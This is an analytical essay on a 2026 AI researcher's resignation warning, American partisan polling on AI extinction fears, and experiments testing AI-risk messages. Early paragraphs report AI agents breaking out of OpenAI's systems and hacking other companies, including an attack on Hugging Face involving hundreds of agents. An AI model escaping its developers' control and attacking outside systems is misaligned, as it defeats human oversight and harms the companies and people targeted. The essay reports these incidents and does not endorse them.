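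The recent incidents could also have helped by giving an extinction warning some of the precedent it normally lacks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a post by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien marking the first anniversary of their book, describes how agents began to break out of OpenAI's systems in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack that month, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents of its own. In late August, the research organization METR reported that the attack had involved hundreds of agents and was worse than it first seemed. Forlini suggests that this gave people a concrete example of AI doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. If so, a warning in September should spread further than the same warning in April, especially among people who had heard about the attack.

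Benton's resignation is a problem for both explanations. Benton resigned from the same company less than two weeks before Coxon, when people were already angry about data centers and METR had just published its findings. The July letter had most of the same advantages, but neither spread as far as Coxon's resignation. So a receptive public wasn't enough, although it may have been necessary for a warning about extinction. It wasn't necessary for every warning about AI, since Shumer's post about jobs did nearly half as well before any of the incidents.

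### Luck, with some planning

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026, the incidents and a series of AI breakthroughs had dried the ground, and Coxon happened to strike the next match. Lambert argues that nobody, including Coxon, knew the post would spread so widely.

Chance may have decided which warning became famous, as it partly decided which songs became hits in the Music Lab experiment. If so, similar posts from the same weeks should have had very different results for no lasting reason, and experts should have been unable to predict which one would become famous. The contrast with Benton and the general surprise both fit this explanation, but experts would also have been surprised if they had misjudged how worried the public was.

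Some of what looks like luck was preparation. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. Lambert suspects that Coxon had told advocacy groups about the plan and asked for help, and calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Coxon's tiny following is therefore a poor guide to how many people could see the post in its first hour. Still, organizations often arrange exclusives with newspapers, and hardly any of these get 100 million views.

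### What could separate the explanations

A blunt accusation, a quick confirmation, a resentful public, recent incidents and a good start were all present in this case, so it cannot show on its own which explanation is right. Each condition may have been necessary, or two of them might have been enough.

X could narrow down the causes with data it presumably already has. A minute-by-minute count of views would show whether the post was growing quickly before Hubinger replied. Records of how each viewer reached the post would separate the algorithm's recommendations from reposts and links in news stories. Comparing users who live near disputed data centers with similar users elsewhere would test whether anger over the centers mattered, ideally after accounting for how interested the users already were in AI.

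Researchers would also need the same data for Leike, Sharma and Benton, and for resignation posts that drew little attention. If twenty researchers accused their employers just as bluntly and nineteen were largely ignored, wording can't be the main reason Coxon's resignation drew so many views. An experiment could vary the wording and whether participants see a colleague's confirmation. A version of Music Lab that used warnings instead of songs could measure the role of luck.

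### Doubts about Coxon and about the claim

The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon told Mills he had been at Anthropic for four months. He had previously spent more than two years at OpenAI, so "three years" is about right for the two companies together. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the extinction claim but defends Coxon against what he calls lies about that record.

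Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so it is hard to argue that he was trying to raise their price, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. A more serious weakness is that Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but worried that competition would make it do so. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon argued the safety work is real but inadequate under that pressure. That claim is more careful than "neither company is acting responsibly" and probably would have spread less well.

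The journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg complained that Coxon gave no specific examples of wrongdoing. Forlini agreed and added that the posts suggested nothing the public could do, although she thought it valuable to hear from insiders. The criticism is fair if one reads the posts as whistleblowing, but Coxon rejects that label and says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. He was in a good position to know, and his colleagues confirmed his account.

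Whether they are right is a separate question. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and similar figures appeared earlier in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites. The typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Colleagues who talk to one another every day also aren't independent sources. Marcus argues that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligent AI would kill every human. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously.

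### How Amodei and politicians responded

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to Osterhout, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with the essay within hours.

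Politicians had reacted even sooner. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the warning "scary as hell", but he said a pause was impossible because China would not stop. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who usually votes with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Courtney Rozen reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and that several Democrats called for new rules. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal then pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

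Sanders was already drafting his bill before Coxon's posts. LaCasse (2026) reported that the resignation was the main motive for another bill, from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. But Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described that bill as already in progress less than 33 hours after the first post, so work on it had probably begun before the post.

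Donald Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax". More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the dangers seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that others in the party thought the AI companies were spreading the warnings to make money.

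## Is fear of AI becoming partisan?

Coxon's warning alarmed politicians in both parties, but Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax. Voters often follow their own party on unfamiliar issues, and American opinion about AI has started to divide along political lines. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals that AI would end humanity, but by 2026 liberals were much more worried. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked, though, and many people in both parties are worried.

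### A reversal between 2023 and 2026

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45% to 44%. Overall concern was 46% in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), so most of the change probably came after 2023.

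Two figures three years apart can't show whether Coxon's resignation had any effect. Pew Research Center has asked a milder question more often, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table shows how many were more concerned than excited.

| | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
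| November 2021 | 31% | about 46% | 37% |
| August 2023 | 46% | 59% | 52% |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 52% |

The party figures come from Pew Research Center (2025) and, for 2026, from Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate, based on the gap of about 15 points that Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) gives for that period.

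Overall concern about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but Democrats had become 10 points more concerned and Republicans 10 points less. Republicans were the more concerned party in 2023, by 13 points, and Democrats were in 2026, by 7 points. The parties were therefore closer together on this question in 2026.

Pew finished its 2026 survey ten weeks before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot explain this reversal. It may have affected opinion afterward, but answers to one question pollsters asked before and after show no sign of that. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Coxon warned about extinction, though, and people could have become more afraid of that without expecting AI to make their daily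 lives worse.

Two polls of voters show the same reversal as Pew's. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. Business Insider reported at the time that 70% of Trump voters saw a threat, compared with 60% of Biden voters. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The two polls asked different questions, so the matching percentages are a coincidence, but the change of direction fits the other polls.

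In 2025, between the two periods, researchers found little partisan division. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults that October and concluded that AI was not a polarized issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In the same month, Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, asked Americans about 16 worries, from job losses to the suffering of AI systems. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties were equally concerned that summer but far apart on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI. These surveys may have been taken as one party's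 level of concern was overtaking the other's.

Age explains part of the change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Younger Americans lean Democratic, so their growing concern raises the party's total. But if a quarter of Democrats are under 30, a 13-point rise among them adds only about 3 points, so most of the party's 10-point increase must have come from older Democrats.

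### How the wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI ranges from 9% to 73%, depending on the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is easy to agree with, because something can potentially threaten survival without being likely to end it. In the Politico poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, but only 17% were almost certain that it could.

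Questions about concern also don't distinguish people who think extinction is likely from people who think it is unlikely but would be terrible. Roser takes Quinnipiac's result to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is probably right if even a tiny risk counts, but the result doesn't show how large they think the risk is.

Setting a time limit in a poll question also affects the answers. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, with no date given. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults and estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10. It also estimated that 72% worried about AI little or not at all, so a campaigner and a skeptic could each have quoted an accurate poll from that month.

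Roser compared five American surveys to see how much such choices affect results on general attitudes. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, which many people chose (37% in Pew's survey), and only 9% in each survey gave the positive answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm. More people were negative than positive in every survey, so the overall direction is much more certain than any particular percentage.

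People's answers about what to do also depend on the options they are given. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development. When Quinnipiac offered a choice of four speeds, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted development to slow but not stop. Many people who back a pause may therefore prefer a slowdown when they can choose one.

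People who fear AI do not all fear what Coxon described, either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

### A gap of zero, or of 24 points

The apparent gap between the parties varies from poll to poll as much as the level of fear does. In an NBC News poll reported by The Greek Courier (2026), Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to view AI negatively. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll for the *Economist*, shows an equally large gap on whether the risks are "very serious". The gap was smaller when Reuters/Ipsos asked about jobs (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*) and when YouGov asked whether any technology, not only AI, might end the human race (*Vast majorities of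 Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*).

The table lists these 2026 results alongside those already described. "Left" means Democrats, liberals or Harris voters, and "right" means Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters.

| Question | Poll | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain AI could destroy humanity | Politico | about 17% | about 17% | about 0 |
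| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Concerned that a technology will end humanity | YouGov | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| At least a moderate chance AI could destroy humanity | Politico | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Concerned about the threat to jobs | Reuters/Ipsos | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| AI development should pause | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | 61% | 44% | 17 |
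| Negative view of AI | NBC News | 56% | 33% | 23 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | *Economist*/YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Some of this variation comes from which answers a pollster counts as concern. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans would call the risks at least somewhat serious. The gap between the parties would be 10 points on that measure but 24 points on "very serious", even though the same people were polled. A general question about whether AI is good or bad may also remind people of the companies that make it and the president who promotes it more directly than a question about the chance of extinction does.

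How pollsters recruit participants could also matter. YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take polls. Roser used only surveys that recruit at random, because volunteers can give very misleading results. In one poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. Pew's 7-point gap is therefore a safer estimate than YouGov's 17-point gap, though the two polls asked different questions. Whatever bias YouGov's volunteers introduce was probably similar in 2023 and 2026, so YouGov's evidence that liberals became more worried is stronger than its evidence of how many people are worried.

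### Likely extinction, minor issue

For most voters, fear of AI does not affect which issues they care about. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

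A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two priorities, while only about 2% thought extinction was likely and included it. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore listed AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are small and rounded, but they suggest that believing AI will probably kill everyone makes a voter hardly more likely to treat it as a priority.

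One explanation is that the belief is shallow. People who have never thought about the question have to answer it in a few seconds, and saying "likely" commits them to nothing. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, suggests that people believe the danger is real but find it theoretical until it affects their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. If that is right, a disaster or a wave of layoffs could quickly make AI a major issue. The poll took place before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned, so AI may already have become more important to voters by the autumn.

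The question also limits the result because each voter could choose only two issues, so AI had to displace something like the cost of living. And an issue does little to help voters choose between candidates if they can't tell which party would handle it better. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% preferred the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in the NBC News poll trusted neither party to deal with AI adequately.

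People who want candidates' positions on AI to influence more votes face a difficulty. Voters may pay more attention to an issue once the parties disagree on it, but that disagreement also gives voters a reason to divide along party lines.

### Are voters following their parties?

Political scientists have found many cases in which voters adopt their party's position after learning it. Gabriel Lenz, for example, followed the same voters through election campaigns and found that they more often changed their policy views to match their preferred politician than changed their preferred politician to match their views. If this is happening with AI, we would expect party leaders to take clearly different positions first and their voters to move apart afterward.

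Some of the evidence fits the idea that fear of AI is becoming partisan. Trump has promoted the industry since returning to office in January 2025, and by June 2026 Republicans had become less concerned than Democrats. In the Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, and 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement did. The 4-point difference is weak evidence on its own.

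A simpler explanation is that people worry more when the other party is in power. Joseph Uscinski's version of that idea did poorly when researchers tested it on beliefs about kale and carrots, but it fits worry about AI better. Republicans were more worried under Biden, the parties were equally worried five months after Trump took office, and Democrats were more worried a year after that. Suppose a Democrat who favors the industry wins the presidency. If voters follow their leaders, Democrats should worry less, and so should Republicans if their own leaders still support AI. If people mainly distrust the party in power, Republicans should become the more worried party again.

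Republican voters have not simply adopted Trump's view of AI. In September 2026, after he had dismissed the dangers, most of his voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% of all Americans thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9% did not. If about 30% of adults are Republicans, opponents of the standards would make up less than a third of the party even if all of them were Republicans.

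Republican politicians are divided too, so Republican voters who look to the party for guidance get different answers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, after objections from Republicans including Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that Trump's voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris's but still wanted safeguards. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation was best. After Coxon's posts, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with a Democrat on an AI safety bill.

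A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that the gap between the parties was 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest for any issue tested, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. On AI, 24% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same job, against 7% on immigration. ScienceBlog concludes that neither side has claimed the issue. But 65 points is a large gap for an issue on which the parties had barely stated their positions, and many people probably answered by choosing the politician they preferred. Opinion about AI could therefore divide quickly once voters see it as a choice between the two parties.

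Concern could also be growing in both parties, but faster among Democrats. The polls support this less well than headlines about rising fear suggest. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in October, a majority too large to come from one party, but this figure alone doesn't show whether concern is growing. In Pew's surveys, overall concern has been flat since 2023. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Conservatives in YouGov's polls were no more worried about extinction in 2026 than three years earlier. Concern is widespread in both parties, but the increase since 2023 is mainly on the left.

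British evidence suggests that American party leaders aren't the whole explanation. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people in Britain with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits in a range of AI uses. Their report appeared when a Labour government was promoting AI use, so neither loyalty to the government nor distrust of it explains the pattern. People on the left may be more suspicious of powerful companies, as the cultural theory described earlier predicts. That theory doesn't easily explain the American figures for 2021 and 2023, when Republicans worried more. But many Republicans then saw technology companies as allies of the Democrats, and several of those companies' leaders attended Trump's inauguration in 2025. Voters may have consistently distrusted companies they saw as their opponents' allies, even as those alliances changed.

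### The example of climate change

Climate change was not always a partisan issue. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s Gallup found that roughly half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans, and the Republican figure fell further over the next two years.

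Until 2008, the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced, while Republicans changed much less. YouGov found a similar pattern on AI, with liberals changing their views and conservatives keeping theirs. Conservatives may therefore still turn against warnings about AI, even though their opinions have been steady so far.

Stable totals can also hide shifts within each party. In 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, while industry groups and many Republicans opposed it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate and found that overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Pew's national figure on AI was also the same in 2023 and 2026, at 52%, although the parties had moved in opposite directions and swapped places.

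Fear of AI could become partisan because of who delivers the warnings. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that prominent Democrats appeared in it more often than Republican skeptics did. They argue that Republican voters turned away from the issue partly in reaction to those Democrats. If they are right, a warning about extinction from AI could lose Republican support even without a Republican campaign against it, because most of the politicians repeating it are Democrats.

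The comparison with climate change has limits. Republicans began as the more worried party on AI, which they never were on climate change, so many of them would have to reject a view they have already held. The limits would also affect different people. Limits on greenhouse gases can raise household fuel bills and threaten jobs in coal and oil regions, many of which vote Republican. Limits on AI would first affect a few companies whose leaders most people distrust (74% had little or no trust in them in Quinnipiac's poll). That could change if much of the country's economic growth came to depend on AI, or if voters came to believe, as Cruz argues, that slowing down would let China win.

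AI is also changing faster than the climate. A voter can ignore a slow rise in temperature for decades but may lose a job to AI within a year. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Direct experience could keep voters in both parties worried, whatever their leaders tell them. It could also divide them in a new way, if the people who lose work to AI and the people who profit from it vote for different parties.

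## Which messages about AI risk move people in tests?

Polls show how worried people already are, but a campaigner choosing between a warning about jobs and one about extinction needs to know what each would change. Several groups have tested this by giving people messages about AI and recording what they thought, preferred or did afterward. Messages about extinction usually do badly against messages about other dangers, but they can still change readers' minds.

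### Picking the best and worst of four

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the digital agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the test included three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four randomly picked messages. From each set, they chose the messages that made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

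Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the summary says it did worst in every group. Messages about weapons that could kill millions did better than messages about extinction, so the size of the danger can't fully explain why existential risk did poorly.

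In this method, called best–worst scaling, each person sees several messages and picks the best and the worst. To score a message, researchers subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times people saw it.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | +0.3 |
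| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 6 | −0.5 |

Forcing people to choose has an advantage over asking for ratings, because people who would give every message nine out of ten still have to say which is better. But the scores are only relative. They add up to zero, so one message can only score well if another scores badly. The table would look the same whether all ten people would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them would.

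A score can also hide disagreement. A message that half the participants pick as best and the other half as worst gets a zero, the same as a message that nobody picks. Two of the three mental health messages seem to have divided people this way. In the example, one person in ten thought extinction was the best reason to act, which might be enough for a campaign that needs a few committed volunteers but not for one that needs a majority.

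The test doesn't show whether participants believed the messages, would share them or would act on them. Participants were predicting their own behavior and comparing messages side by side, whereas people outside a survey usually come across one warning at a time.

The main limitation is the number of messages, not the number of participants. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, but the result for each theme depends on only three sentences. One mental health message, in which a user said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three other sentences about extinction might have done better or worse than the ones in the test.

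The organizations also had a stake in the result, because the test appeared in a paper that urges campaigners to lead with everyday harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, so they had no reason to want warnings about it to fail. They hope that safety testing and independent audits, introduced to protect jobs or children, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

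The test took place almost 11 months before Coxon's resignation. The huge reach of those posts doesn't contradict the test's result, since viewing a post differs from signing a petition. But by the time of the resignation, OpenAI had also disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and extinction might rank higher if the test were repeated now.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches to measure attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. In August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide, searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Perhaps the death made people think about rules, and news reports about it may also have mentioned regulation, leading readers to look it up.

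### From preference to action

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. It had registered its method in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results as scores on an index. Environmental harm scored highest at 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The index ranks the harms but doesn't show how many more people would act on one than on another.

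More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a prediction about signing, but the overall figure doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which fits the earlier evidence on sharing. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and that affected others they felt responsible for.

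Extinction came last in both countries, so the result probably doesn't depend on how one test worded its messages. The results differ more on jobs, which came first in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain. One reason may be that the American test had no messages about the environment. In a best–worst test, adding a strong message can lower the previous winner's ranking without making it less persuasive. The Seismic Foundation's own focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

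Social Change Lab wanted to help campaigners too, and its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety advocates could use immediately. The results may also date quickly. The researchers noticed a surge of anger about child safety in participants' written answers in the week when a scandal peaked over users making fake nude images with the chatbot Grok.

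*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that behavior outside surveys shows the same pattern. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and people in the town had a specific decision to oppose. The post also gives a counterexample, in which a three-person team from ControlAI used warnings of extinction to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. Such warnings may still work on politicians, who can do more about the risk, even if they do poorly with voters.

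### A victim of a weapon that doesn't exist yet

Extinction warnings usually lack an identifiable victim. To test whether having one affects people's concern about AI, researchers asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

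Every story raised concern, and the versions with a victim raised it more. Participants found those versions more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that the vividness explained the difference. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. So a story can be compelling even if the danger it describes hasn't happened yet.

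This seems to conflict with the research on charities, in which a single victim made little or no difference to donations, but the outcomes were different. Unlike donating, saying that you are more concerned costs nothing, and the researchers measured concern immediately after the story. They also didn't vary vividness separately, so something else about the victim stories could have caused both the vividness and the concern. The nerve agent story was also about one person's death. A writer could use the same technique to describe one family during an extinction, but the experiment doesn't show whether readers would then worry about extinction or only about nerve agents.

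Stories about individuals can also obscure the causes of a problem. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a system that helps people work with an AI to write a story about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. The stories made the consequences concrete but sometimes left the institutions and policies behind them abstract. Adding detail didn't always make a story more credible, because a detail that was plausible at first could stop fitting when participants took the story in a new direction.

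### Changing minds in a single sitting

The best–worst test compared messages with one another, so it couldn't show how a warning of extinction affects someone who just reads it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterward, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

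The data were about 147,000 times as likely if participants' views about society had changed as if they hadn't. For safety testing the figure was 37, but participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading the packet, so their confidence may have seemed to fall because the later questions were harder to agree with. The same problem affects the questions about humans losing control of AI, where the evidence for a change was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of a group that had read something else.

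Their main experiment, which did have comparison groups, tested wording by having another 718 people read neutral articles about AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody fully understands how models "think", and others referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to participants' views. Campaigners may therefore gain more from choosing what to say about AI than from adjusting how human it sounds, at least when people read a message only once.

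The event at Harvard University in March 2026 is the clearest example of people raising their estimates of extinction risk, but it is weak evidence about the public. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose by only about 6 points.

The median rose so much more because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so one person moving from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range can raise it from 50% to 70%. The average is a better guide to how far this audience moved.

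The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised their estimates. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from a moderator and questions from the audience.

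There was no control group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. Some of the increase may have come from listeners wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed by the talk than those who answered both.

Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups were very small, but this fits the idea that people learn most from arguments they haven't heard before, and suggests that a talk like this would have less effect on people who already know the arguments.

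### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics say that even a successful warning about extinction does damage, because it draws attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and other harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

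Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. In both experiments that used a five-point scale, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point. In the first experiment, ratings of present harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

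One result did fit the critics' argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the third and largest experiment found no clear change. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect from reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

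The experiments also tested only part of the critics' argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual attitudes don't determine how institutions set their agendas or where funding, expertise and regulators' attention go. People can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a legislature with one day for hearings on AI has to divide the time between them. If every witness talks about extinction, deepfakes get no time, even if voters' views haven't changed.

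That is a good reply, but it shows only that institutions could be distracted, not that they have been. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' case into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it. But the launch of ChatGPT could explain both the talk and the investment, because it attracted investors and made people worry about where the technology was heading. Even if talk of extinction did bring in investment, that wouldn't show that anyone stopped working on present harms. Checking this would require records such as grants, hearings and regulators' staffing from before and after extinction became a prominent issue.

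### Who gives the warning, and what it asks for

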